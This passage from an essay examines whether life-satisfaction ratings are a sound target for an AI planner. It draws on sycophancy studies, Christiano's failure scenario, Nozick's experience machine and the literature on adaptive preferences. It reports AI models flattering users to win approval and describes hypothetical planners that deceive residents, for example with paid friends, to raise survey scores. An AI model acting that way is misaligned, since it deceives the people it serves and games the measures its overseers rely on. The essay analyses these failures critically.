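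OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't clearly show the effect of approval ratings alone. Its early explanation was that the changes together had weakened another signal that had been keeping flattery in check. But the board could face a similar decision. It might have a forecast of 8.3 and good trial results in favor of a plan, and against it only the unease of a few experienced teachers who had visited the trial towns.

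In a more controlled study of flattery, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI models 11,587 requests and descriptions of things people had done or were thinking of doing. The models endorsed the person's actions 49% more often than human respondents did. The set included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer of every post chosen, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. One person had hung rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The Decoder reports that the most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up commendable.

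Cheng and her colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one of them, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model, which the researchers had randomly set to flatter them or not. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 25% more in the right, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people read a single reply to an imagined conflict. Participants nevertheless trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that people rated the flattering model's replies about 9% higher in quality.

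The same change to a model therefore raised its ratings and made people less willing to make peace. However, the researchers measured people's intentions after one conversation, not what they later did. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Newer models may also flatter less than GPT-4o did.

People's willingness to act on advice is another form of approval, and it can also be a poor guide to benefit. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, which had been given one of eight sets of instructions. A control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later,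 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the control group. More than 60% followed even the highest-stakes advice.

The researchers combined a set of mood and health questionnaires into one wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed personal problems scored slightly lower than those who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was also true in the hobby group. Motivated people may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

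This trial doesn't show that the advice was useless. Everyone in it talked to a chatbot, so nobody knows how the participants would have fared without one, and one conversation may be too little to change someone's life. People also reject some of what chatbots tell them: *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. But if a company judged its chatbot by how often people took its advice, it would think the personal conversations had done much more good than the chats about hobbies.

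### Rating a reply and rating a life

A defender of the approval rule could say that all this evidence concerns the wrong kind of rating. A user rates a reply seconds after reading it, usually before she has acted on it, whereas a resident in year thirty is rating a life she has lived for decades. If flattery had ended two of her friendships and her marriage, she should report lower life satisfaction, but a thumbs-up given right after the flattering reply would have come too early to reflect those losses.

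Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that what a person wants to hear during a conversation often differs from what serves her best, and that good mentors and therapists earn trust by saying unwelcome things. They think AI companies should offer a version of their chatbots optimised for users' long-term wellbeing, using delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals. By this standard, a life satisfaction survey is a better target than a thumbs-up because it can come years later.

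However, two of the problems they raise also apply to life satisfaction. One is that individual users' ratings leave out effects on other people. Most of the British interviewees likewise considered only their own circumstances.

The other problem is that feedback about the distant future is scarce and noisy, so developers train on whatever they can collect quickly and in large amounts. A company that wanted its Planner to maximise satisfaction in year thirty couldn't wait thirty years for each training example. It would probably use monthly surveys, or ratings from the companions' daily conversations, and might then get a system that is good at making individual months pleasant rather than at maximising satisfaction in year thirty.

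Flattery can also affect a resident's life rating more than the defender assumes. She may have lost her friends and still rate her life 9 because her companion has assured her for twenty years that the friends were at fault. Cheng's experiments can't show whether this would happen, because they lasted only a single session.

### Images that make a model report happiness

In a much stranger example, a search for high scores led far from anything its designers would have thought of. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* describes research from 2026 in which Richard Ren and his colleagues measured what they call the functional wellbeing of language models. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of this research, notes that Ren's team stayed agnostic about whether models have conscious experiences.

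The team had models choose between pairs of options, then searched for inputs that the models would prefer as strongly as possible. They call the results "euphorics". One is a string of text about warm sunlight, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. Others are small images that the team adjusted pixel by pixel, which look like noise to people. Models shown one of these images described kittens, baby pandas and smiley faces. In contrived tests, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life.

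The search used only the models' choices between options, but the euphorics also made the models report more happiness and write in a more positive tone. Ren and his colleagues take this as evidence that all three measures reflect the same underlying thing. A more worrying explanation is that the three measures can go wrong together. If so, a board that checked life satisfaction against a second question about mood wouldn't catch a plan that inflated both answers.

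These results illustrate that the highest-scoring option may look nothing like the good options people had in mind when they chose the measure. They aren't evidence about people. Researchers can feed a model millions of slightly different images and compute how each pixel affects its choices, but nobody can do anything comparable to a resident.

### Would people notice?

*What failure looks like*, the essay in which Christiano contrasted reported satisfaction with a good life, drew a good deal of criticism, including the objection that people notice when a target produces absurd results. For example, the mathematician George Dantzig, who invented an efficient method for finding the best solution to certain problems with many constraints, later used a computer to plan his own diet. He told his wife he would eat whatever it produced, and the first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He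 took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 stock cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and settled for a common-sense diet. On this view, people often apply a new method too widely at first, then stop using it where it doesn't work.

But Dantzig could tell that the diet was absurd before he ate anything. The board wants a satisfaction score because it can't tell from reading the plan whether it is absurd. Dantzig's computer also only made suggestions, whereas a plan for the region would change people's lives while the board worked out what was wrong.

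OpenAI's flattering update gives some support to both sides. A company pursued a measurable signal and got something it didn't want, and critics in 2019 could fairly say that real cases of this were hard to find. But the company noticed within days and could go back to an earlier version of the model. The region couldn't be restored this way ten years into its plan, because firms would have closed and people would have lost skills they once used at work.

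Other critics expect AI systems to help with corrections. Even fairly trustworthy systems could help people find flaws in plans and build better systems. This may well work for flaws that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a faulty sum on page 4,000 of a plan. It works less well if people can't check what the systems report either. If developers trained a critic system on the board's approval, it might mainly find the flaws that the board likes to hear about.

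Some readers also doubted that AI would favour measurable goals for long. They argued that people and companies already chase targets, and that a system with general intelligence should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano answered that he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong, not a necessary feature of AI. Whether or not he is right about AI in general, the approval rule requires the board to choose the option with the best predicted result. Even a Planner that understood perfectly what makes a life good would have to compete on predicted answers, because the board considers only those.

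Readers who found the scenario plausible disagreed about what it would be like to live in. Some pictured people leading worse lives than they do today. Another pictured everyone alive leading an excellent life but having little say over what happens in the long run. In the second world, residents could honestly answer 9 and be right about their own lives. Their answers would reflect the loss of control only if they minded it.

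## The experience machine and satisfaction based on false beliefs

Residents can also honestly rate their lives a 9 and be wrong about them. Suppose the region's plan secretly pays some residents to befriend lonely ones. A woman whose closest friends are paid may rate her life as highly as a woman whose friends really like her, and nobody reading the survey results could tell the two apart. Philosophers have argued about cases like this since the 1970s, usually using the example of an experience machine.

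### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines that neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you were actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two. While in the tank, you would think it was all really happening. Other people could use machines too, so nobody would need you to stay outside. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

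Nozick expected people to refuse, and gave three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone who had floated in a tank for years was brave or kind. Finally, the machine would confine us to a world people had made, with no contact with any deeper reality.

He then imagined better machines. One would turn us into whatever sort of person we wanted to be, and another would produce in the world any result we would have produced ourselves. He found these disturbing too, because the machines would be living our lives for us.

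In 1989, Nozick added a case that doesn't involve a machine. A man is proud of his art, but his critics and friends only pretend to admire it and laugh behind his back. His partner has secret affairs and his children detest him. He never finds out, and his life feels wonderful to him. Nozick thought few of us would want such a life for our children. This case should worry the board more than the experience machine does, because a plan could produce such a life without any new neuroscience.

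### The argument and its survey version

Nozick's argument can be put in three lines:

1. A life in the machine can feel as good as any real life.
2. Some real life that feels less good is better for the person living it.
3. So how a life feels doesn't settle how good it is for that person.

The argument is usually aimed at hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. In *The Experience Machine*, Bramble (2016) gives a shorter version: if hedonism were true, plugging into the machine would be best for you, but plugging in wouldn't be best for you, so hedonism is false.

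The experience machine argument is easy to adapt to the approval rule, which uses people's judgements of their lives rather than their feelings. A woman in the machine who believes that she has written a great novel and married happily could sincerely rate her life 10. A real novelist with mixed reviews and a difficult marriage might rate hers 7. If the real novelist's life is better, the rule ranks the two lives in the wrong order, and a sincere 10 doesn't show that a life is good.

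That last step needs more than the second premise, though. Someone could think that the novelist's life is better but that life in the machine is still fairly good. Choosing the plan with the highest score would then sometimes favour the worse life, but every life that scores above a set level might still be good. To conclude that a person answering 10 may not have a good life, we would have to think that life in the machine is not good. Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide", but many people who would refuse the machine wouldn't judge it that harshly.

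### Whether a machine could feel that good

Some philosophers deny the first premise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Bramble argued that artificial intelligence was too poor at language and facial expressions to provide the full pleasures of love and friendship. The article calls this a fair description of mid-2010s technology, but replies that Nozick asks us to imagine a machine that works perfectly.

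Another objection is that the pleasure of acting freely requires real freedom. Bramble points out that the machine could give people better options and let them choose, instead of feeding them a fixed sequence of experiences.

A stranger objection is that the machine would have to erase your memory of plugging in, which might end your existence and leave somebody else enjoying the experiences. But if someone connected you while you slept, there would be no such memory to erase, and Bramble thinks being connected still wouldn't seem best for you.

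None of these objections helps the approval rule much. The deceived artist has ordinary experiences in the ordinary world, and he would also rate his life highly.

### Asking people who are already inside

The second premise is harder to defend, because it depends on how people react to a very odd case. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the case in 2010. He asked undergraduates to imagine learning that their brains had been connected to an experience machine by mistake and that their lives so far had been a computer program. They could go back to that life or leave it for reality. He used three versions of the story, and 24 students read each one.

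The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% of participants chose reality when the story didn't say what their real life was like. Only 13% did when they would wake up in a maximum security prison, and 50% did when they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. If reality mattered a great deal to people, we would expect nearly all of them to choose it when their real life was the one in Monaco.

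De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. The philosopher Dan Weijers gives an example in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013), in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, then offered a free swap. About half should have wanted the other gift, but only about 10% swapped. On this explanation, people refuse Nozick's machine because they are used to living outside it, and would refuse to leave if they were used to living inside. De Brigard still defends the explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) and adds that people may also be avoiding risk.

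These samples are very small. If 12 of 24 students choose Monaco, the true figure among similar students could be from about 30% to 70%. The reversed case also has the same fault as the original, because it makes the machine the familiar option.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias in both directions. He first gave Nozick's own story to 79 students, and 66 of them preferred reality. About a third of those 66 gave reasons that ignored Nozick's instructions, such as a fear that the machine would break down.

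Weijers then wrote a version about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. Of 77 students, 54.5% said Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life.

The share in favour of the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's story and this one. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) attributes 16 of these points to removing distracting details, 12 to asking about a stranger, and 12 to having Boris live half his life in each place. Status quo bias may therefore explain less than De Brigard's results suggest, although people probably feel less of it when they decide for a stranger.

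In the same talk, Weijers described a test of another explanation, that people don't want to lose the people they love. He presented a carefully worded version of the machine scenario to 140 Americans online, and 42% said accepting would be best for them. He told another 101 people that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, and 68% said they should accept.

| Case | People asked | Favoured the machine |
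|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original story | 79 | 16% |
| Already inside, reality not described | 24 | 46% |
| Already inside, reality is a prison | 24 | 87% |
| Already inside, reality is wealth in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, who has lived half his life in each | 77 | 55% |
| Carefully worded offer | 140 | 42% |
| The same offer after family and friends have gone into machines | 101 | 68% |

These results contradict the claim that nearly everyone rejects the machine however the question is put. But they don't show that people place no value on reality. Someone who stays outside for her husband's sake cares about a real relationship, and she can consistently accept the machine once he has gone. People may also think that reality matters but that pleasure matters more. Rowland (2017) argues in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that many people hold this view, which would explain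 why far more students chose to stay in the machine when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill that gives people very pleasant experiences. When offered the machine, 29% of people chose it, while 53% chose the pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the two cases don't test the same question, because the pill doesn't change what a person perceives. Someone who takes it still has a real job and real friends, but her feelings no longer fit what happens to her. People seem to mind this less than living in a false world. The board therefore can't count on public disgust to stop a plan that keeps residents content with drugs.

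### What people would choose and what is good for them

All these studies measure judgments about what someone should choose, but the second premise is about which life is better for the person living it. Some of Weijers's participants refused the machine because they had responsibilities to others, and a philosopher in a study by Guido Löhr said that his girlfriend would be sad. Those are good reasons to stay outside, but they don't show that life inside would be bad for the person who entered.

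Weijers and Rowland told participants to ignore effects on other people, but people don't always manage to. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much. In Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, 46% of the philosophers who preferred reality had misread or ignored part of the story, compared with 39% of other people. Löhr also describes people who would refuse the machine themselves but advise a stranger to enter it permanently.

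Bramble thinks Nozick asked what we would choose only to help us see that plugging in wouldn't be best for someone. If so, the argument doesn't depend on what we would choose. We can instead ask whether it would be best for a friend to spend her life in a machine that will never fail, and Bramble thinks most people would say no. Critics reply that the biases affecting our choices may also affect this judgement.

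The philosopher Eden Lin suggests a narrower comparison between two lives that are exactly alike from the inside, one in contact with reality and one in a machine. The question is which is better for the person living it. Nobody has to choose between the lives, neither is the reader's own, and the machine offers no extra pleasure. If the real life is even slightly better, then something besides experience affects how well a life goes.

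Rowland tried something close to this by changing the story of Boris so that he would be equally happy in either life. Of 81 people, 73 said he should choose the real one. Seven of the other eight seemed to have ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more enjoyable.

The survey didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 said it made no difference, and that most explained why reality mattered in itself. A bigger problem is that Boris gives up nothing by living in reality. Someone who is 99% sure that only experience matters should still choose the real life, because it has a 1% chance of being better and no chance of being worse. The result therefore can't show how much people value reality. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer add that a real novelist or scientist benefits others, so we may prefer the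 real life because it is morally better rather than because it is better for the person.

Even so, Lin's comparison creates a problem for the approval rule. If he is right, two plans can both score 8.3 while one is better for residents because their satisfaction under it rests on true beliefs. But his argument doesn't show how much better it is, or whether residents are better off deceived at 8.3 than undeceived at 7.4.

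### The deceived businessman

The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues and community respect him. Kagan asks us to imagine a second life that feels exactly the same, but in which everyone is deceiving him for their own gain.

If a survey asked him to rate his life, he would give the same answer in both cases, perhaps a 9, and for the same reasons, but those reasons are true only in the first life. In the second, his 9 accurately records what he thinks of a life he doesn't have. He would still give that rating if he reflected for an hour, used the scale exactly as his neighbours do and answered honestly.

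The businessman's case limits the argument that people are authorities on their own lives. He is the best judge of how he feels and how much a loving family matters to him, but not of whether his wife loves him, which depends on her. A life evaluation combines what a person cares about with what they believe they have, and they can easily be wrong about what they have.

Some people think a deception that the businessman never notices can't harm him. Bramble notes that many people feel an event can benefit or harm someone only if it affects their experiences, and that this is much of hedonism's appeal. People who hold this view could still agree that the 9 is based on a mistake but deny that the mistake harms him.

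### What theories of wellbeing imply about her

Suppose the woman in the machine answers 10 and will never learn the truth. Theories of wellbeing disagree about how well her life is going.

For a hedonist, if someone in the experience machine rates her satisfaction with her life a 10 and feels as good as that suggests, her life is going extremely well. But the hedonist would want a record of her feelings as well as her rating, since people can be satisfied with lives they don't enjoy. The philosopher Fred Feldman has proposed a version of hedonism on which pleasure counts for more when it is about something true. If a pleasure based on a false belief counts for only a third as much, 90 units of pleasure in the machine are worth 30, so a real life with 40 units is better.

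Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. The woman in the machine wants a husband who loves her and has no husband at all, so her life is going much worse than she thinks. But if she only ever wanted certain experiences, she has what she wanted, and a desire theorist must accept that the machine is good for people like her, even though most people find such a life unattractive. Nozick didn't accept this, because he thought contact with reality mattered whether or not anyone wanted it. Bramble therefore argues that the machine is a problem for desire theories too.

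On an objective list theory, certain things are good for people even if they don't want them. Lists typically include friendship, knowledge and achievement as well as pleasure. The woman has plenty of pleasure but no friends, and she hasn't written the novel. How badly her life is going depends on how much each item counts, and there is no agreed way to decide that.

The philosopher Wayne Sumner comes closest to the approval rule. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argues that a person's wellbeing consists in authentic happiness, which includes being satisfied with her life. Her happiness is authentic if it is informed and autonomous, meaning that it doesn't depend on ignorance of facts that matter to her or on standards that others have imposed on her. The second condition is important when people have had few options. A fact matters only if knowing it would change her evaluation,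 so her 10 shows that she is doing well if she would still give it after learning about the tank, but not if she would be horrified.

Sumner therefore lets each person judge how well her life is going, but she must be judging the life she actually has. Anyone who equates wellbeing with life satisfaction, without this condition, must conclude that the woman in the machine is doing almost as well as possible.

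### Asking again after telling the truth

A board that adopted Sumner's standard would ask how residents would rate their lives if they knew the relevant facts. This is a stricter test than the ordinary score, because residents would have to be satisfied now and stay satisfied if they learned the truth. It also makes deception less useful to the Planner, since hiding an unpleasant fact would no longer raise the score.

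Consider the plan with paid friends. Suppose that 20% of residents have such friends without knowing it, and that each would lower her rating by three points if she found out. The informed average is then 8.3 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.7, which is still above the 7.4 forecast without the plan. If 30% of residents have paid friends, the informed average falls to 7.4, and the plan's whole advantage disappears. (People have unfaithful partners and false friends without the plan too, so the board should work out an informed average for both futures.)

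The board could estimate the three points by telling a random sample of residents the truth and asking them to rate their lives again. But telling someone that her friend is paid may end the friendship, so her rating of her life now would partly measure the damage done by telling her. The board should instead ask her to rate the past year, given what she now knows. Her answer on the day she finds out may mostly reflect shock. A year later she may have got used to the news, and the board would have to decide which answer to believe.

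It would also have to choose which facts to disclose. Nearly everyone is wrong about something important, and a cruel enough selection of truths could probably lower anyone's rating. One solution is to describe possible discoveries to residents, without saying which are true, and ask which would change how they rate their lives. This avoids breaking up friendships, but it relies on people predicting their own reactions, which they often do badly.

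A disclosure test can also cover only what the board knows. If the Planner designed the companions, it may have information about the residents' friendships that no person has.

About half of De Brigard's students would have gone back into the machine after learning the truth. Residents who still answer 9 once they know the truth may similarly be attached to the only life they know. Sumner could accept their 9 if they were informed and their standards were their own, but Nozick would still say that they were missing something.

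### The hedonist's reply

Hedonists can explain our dislike of the experience machine without conceding that the machine is bad for us. The philosopher Roger Crisp suggests that early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and so more likely to survive. Matthew Silverstein argues that people who want to stay in touch with reality usually end up happier, which strengthens the desire until it no longer seems to be about happiness. On either account, a habit formed in a world where deception usually made people miserable makes us dislike a machine that would make us happy.

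Bramble raises good questions about this reply. It isn't clear how wanting contact with reality would lead someone to judge that such contact is good for other people. The reply may also undermine the judgement that pleasure is good, since evolution presumably gave us our liking for pleasure as well. A hedonist has to explain why the reply undermines only the judgement about reality.

Hedonists also have a practical reason to oppose most plans that depend on deception, because people tend to find out. If a resident with a paid friend has a 5% chance of learning the truth each year, her chance of learning it within thirty years is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The misery that followed could easily outweigh the pleasure of the friendship. But this objection gets weaker as the Planner gets better at hiding the truth. If no resident would ever find out, a consistent hedonist has to say that the residents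 lose nothing by being deceived.

### Chalmers on virtual worlds

Living in a virtual world doesn't have to involve false beliefs. In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that virtual worlds are real, that the things in them are real digital objects, and that people can live meaningful lives there. He thinks interactive virtual worlds differ from Nozick's machine in an important way because in them "you make real choices rather than simply living out a script" (quoted in Church Life Journal's *The Experience Machine Thought Experiment Expanded*).

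Suppose the region's residents spend most of their time in a shared virtual city. They know it is virtual, the people they meet there are other residents, and they can leave. A woman who says she has close friends is right, because other people in the city care about her. If she spends ten years designing a virtual concert hall where others gather to hear music, she has achieved something. This answers Nozick's first worry, because she is doing things and not just seeming to. It also answers most of his second, because she can be brave or kind to real people.

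His third worry still applies, because the city would be no deeper than what people or their machines had made. But someone who works in an office and spends her evenings on novels and films already lives mostly among man-made things, and few would say this ruins her life.

In 1989, Nozick considered a machine that gives everyone coordinated parts of the same illusion. He found it less objectionable than a private machine, but still objectionable. The virtual city avoids the illusion, but if the Planner filled it with simulated neighbours and told residents that these neighbours were human, many of the residents' friendships would be as unreal as those in the tank.

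### Which futures would pass

Suppose the board is considering three plans, each with a forecast average above its set level, so the approval rule would pass all three. In the first, every resident unknowingly lives in a private machine. In the second, residents live in the ordinary region, but many have paid friends and don't know it. In the third, residents knowingly live in the shared virtual city. The table shows when a supporter of each theory could agree that the plan was good for residents.

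| | Private machines | Paid friends | Shared virtual city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | If life feels as good as the ratings suggest | The same, and few residents find out | If life feels as good as the ratings suggest |
| Desire theories | Only if residents want nothing beyond experiences | Only if residents don't mind whether friends are sincere | If residents get what they want there |
| Objective lists | Probably not, as friendship and achievement are missing | Only if other goods make up for the false friendships | If virtual achievements count |
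| Authentic happiness | Only if the truth wouldn't change residents' ratings | The same | If residents' standards are their own |

Chalmers's argument mostly affects the last column. Someone who accepts it has much less reason to reject a plan just because it would make life virtual, but the argument doesn't support secret machines or paid friends.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2021 study in which K. Inglis asked participants at a university in China about a future where every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives constant pure pleasure, without any virtual world. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future that we should want to achieve. The encyclopedia warns that some participants may have imagined the pleasure as boring or disgusting, which the scenario rules out, and that asking about everyone may bring in moral objections. The approval rule would still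 rank this future at or near the top, provided the people connected to the machines could answer the survey.

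## Satisfaction with bad conditions and people whom no survey asks

The deceived businessman would presumably rate his life lower if he learned the truth. Other people know exactly how they live and are satisfied with conditions almost everyone else would call bad. If they are satisfied only because they never expected anything better, telling them the facts may not change their answers. Even if the residents judge their own lives wisely, the survey also leaves out everyone who can't answer it.

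### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used this story to explain adaptive preferences, in which people turn against something because they can't have it. According to Ingrid Robeyns's *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* (LibreTexts), Elster thought this happens unconsciously, in reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach.

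Elster was criticising utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much welfare as possible. If welfare consists in getting what you want, the fox loses nothing when somebody fences off the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he will never get them. Elster asked why we should choose between social arrangements by what people want when the arrangements may have shaped those wants.

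The approval rule faces this problem directly. Suppose a plan closes the region's universities because machines now do the research. In year thirty, residents who never had the chance to study may find the idea of studying tedious and rate their lives 8. The board would be approving the closure partly because residents don't mind it, when they don't mind it because of the closure. Correcting for differences in scale use wouldn't lower their ratings, because these residents aren't using the scale differently.

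The economist Amartya Sen argued against measuring wellbeing by happiness or satisfied desires, because people adapt to bad conditions. He wrote that a person who is underfed, homeless and ill can still be quite happy if she has learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". Sen's alternative, the capability approach, is to ask what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat properly or go to school.

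The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, uses the same idea to argue that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy, including some that women have about their own lives. One of her examples is Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma didn't protest, and she put up with a husband who spent his earnings on himself. As Nussbaum tells it, she didn't waste energy getting upset about things she couldn't change.

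Jayamma's silence doesn't show that she was satisfied, though. She may have stopped wanting equal pay, or she may have wanted it badly and seen no point in asking. A life satisfaction survey would miss the problem only in the first case, because in the second she might well have given a low score.

### Illness in Kerala, Bihar and the United States

*Health* (Sen, 2002), an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, offers evidence that people can fail to notice what is wrong with their own lives. Kerala has the longest life expectancy of any Indian state, about 74 years, and nearly all its young people can read. Yet Keralans report by far the most illness in India. People in Bihar die younger and have very poor schools and clinics, but their reported illness is among the lowest in the country. In Sen's disease-by-disease comparison, Americans report even more illness than Keralans. Judged by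 these reports alone, Bihar would be the healthiest of the three places and the United States the least healthy.

Sen's explanation is that education and contact with doctors help people recognise their illnesses. Where many people are ill and few ever see a doctor, treatable symptoms can come to seem normal.

The comparison mixes data from different decades. In the printed version of Sen's editorial, the life expectancies come from the mid-1990s, but the illness reports come from the mid-1970s for India and the mid-1980s for the United States. This weakness probably doesn't matter much, since Kerala has continued to report more illness than India as a whole. *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants* gives 2018 rates of 294 reported illnesses per 1,000 people in Kerala and 79 in all of India.

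A bigger problem is that Kerala may really have more illness. Good clinics keep people alive with diseases that would have killed them in Bihar. Sen notes that the pattern also holds among people of the same age, so Kerala's older population can't fully explain it. But more of Kerala's sick sixty-year-olds may have survived to answer the survey.

Testing the people who answer avoids this difficulty. In *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, Onur and Velamuri (2018) compared what Indians said about their health with diagnostic tests on the same individuals. The reports substantially understated high blood pressure and lung disease. This is good evidence that people overlook illnesses, though many may not have known they had high blood pressure, since it often causes no symptoms.

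A doctor can show that someone who says she is well has lung disease, but no test can show that someone who says she is satisfied is not. Sen accepts that people can't be wrong about whether they are in pain, and life satisfaction is similar because a person knows better than anyone else whether she is satisfied. But satisfaction also resembles illness, because she has to decide what counts as a normal or decent life, and she learns this largely from the lives around her.

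Life satisfaction doesn't follow the pattern Sen found for illness. It is lower in poor countries and has fallen sharply in places such as Afghanistan and Yemen, so people don't adapt completely to poverty and war. They may adapt more fully to a lack that everyone around them shares and nobody mentions. A poor family in Bihar can see on television how rich people live, but a child there might never hear of anyone who went to university.

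### The argument in steps

The case against the approval rule can be put as follows:

1. Some people who live in poor conditions for a long time lower their standards to match.
2. People judge how satisfied they are by their own standards.
3. So some people in poor conditions report high satisfaction because their standards have fallen.
4. Such conditions can be bad for a person even if she is satisfied with them.
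5. So high reported satisfaction isn't sufficient grounds for calling a person's life good.

There is some evidence for the first premise. LibreTexts describes research by Tania Burchardt on British people born in 1970, whose aspirations depended on their social and economic background. Past deprivation also strongly influenced whether those who could stay in full-time education at sixteen chose to do so. But these findings are about ambitions and choices, and a teenager with modest ambitions may still be dissatisfied with her life. David Clark, who studies development, concluded in 2009 that the evidence gives only limited support to the claim that poor people adapt. The argument requires only that some people adapt, but the board would want to know whether they were a few hundred people or most of the region.

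The British interviews support the second premise, since people explained their ratings by comparing their lives with standards of their own.

The fourth premise is the one that a defender of the rule should attack. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, describes a view he calls subjectivism, on which each person decides what makes her own life go well. He gives the example of a painter who is poor, unsuccessful and miserable but firmly believes that his life is better than it would be if he became an accountant. It seems odd to insist that accountancy would be better for him. If subjectivism is true, the satisfied residents of a region without universities are doing well, and their low standards are no objection. (Plant himself ends up rejecting subjectivism.)

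However, someone could trust the painter's judgement and still doubt the residents'. The painter knows roughly what accountants do and has turned that life down, but nobody has offered the residents a university education.

Subjectivists also can't treat a rating as final. Plant imagines a man who was very satisfied with his life as a hard-partying student but concludes in old age that it was going badly at the time. Subjectivism allows him to revise his verdict, and Plant counts this as part of its appeal. The residents may likewise revise the answers they give about life under the plan in year thirty. But the man's later verdict isn't obviously more correct than his earlier one, since he may only have become more puritanical.

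### In defence of adapted preferences

Everyone adapts to some extent. A girl who wants to be a concert pianist may discover at eighteen that she isn't good enough, take a job teaching the piano, and come to prefer teaching. Her preference changed because the options she had changed, but it would be absurd to tell her that she doesn't really like her work.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many preferences of this kind are fully rational and worth pursuing. Our preferences usually give us some reason to act on them, and he sees no general reason to treat adapted ones differently. His test is whether the person endorses the preference when she reflects on it. If the piano teacher thinks about how she came to love teaching and is glad of it, her preference passes.

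Bruckner admits that it is hard to say what counts as proper reflection. A person might endorse something quite irrational after brief thought, but nobody could meet a standard that required full information about every alternative. He also rejects the objection that someone who sets her aims very low to avoid disappointment is wasting her life. Many people would find that objection convincing, particularly about a talented person.

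Bruckner's test is also easier to pass in the region than it should be. Residents would reflect using ideas they got from their schools and AI companions, perhaps while talking with a companion. If the plan has taught them to want little, they may well endorse those limited desires.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, defends the mere-difference view of disability, which holds that being disabled makes a person different but doesn't by itself make her worse off. Barnes has also criticised the use of adaptive preferences to discount what disabled people say about their lives. People adapt to harmless changes as well as harmful ones, so an observer who dismisses a blind woman's satisfaction as mere adaptation is assuming that blindness is bad for her, which is the point in dispute. A prejudiced observer could dismiss gay people's satisfaction in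 the same way.

This is a strong reply, and the evidence that many severely disabled people report good lives makes it more pressing. The reply means the board can't show that a condition is bad by pointing out that people have adapted to it. The board needs another reason to think so, such as Sen's point that people in Bihar die younger. Once it has one, adaptation may explain why the survey didn't detect the harm.

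Some philosophers respond by separating what is good for a person from what others owe her. A wheelchair user may be right that her life is going as well as anyone's, and her city may still owe her a ramp into the library. If the city accepts this distinction, it can provide the ramp without telling her she is wrong about her own life, but it also has to accept that her satisfaction doesn't determine what it owes her.

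### When to doubt a preference

The philosopher Serene Khader tries to identify when adapted preferences deserve doubt without treating the people who have them as irrational. According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she calls a person's preference adaptive if it conflicts with their basic flourishing, they formed it in conditions that don't support basic flourishing, and they might be persuaded to change it by examining it and experiencing better conditions. The piano teacher's preference doesn't meet the first condition, so it isn't adaptive by Khader's definition.

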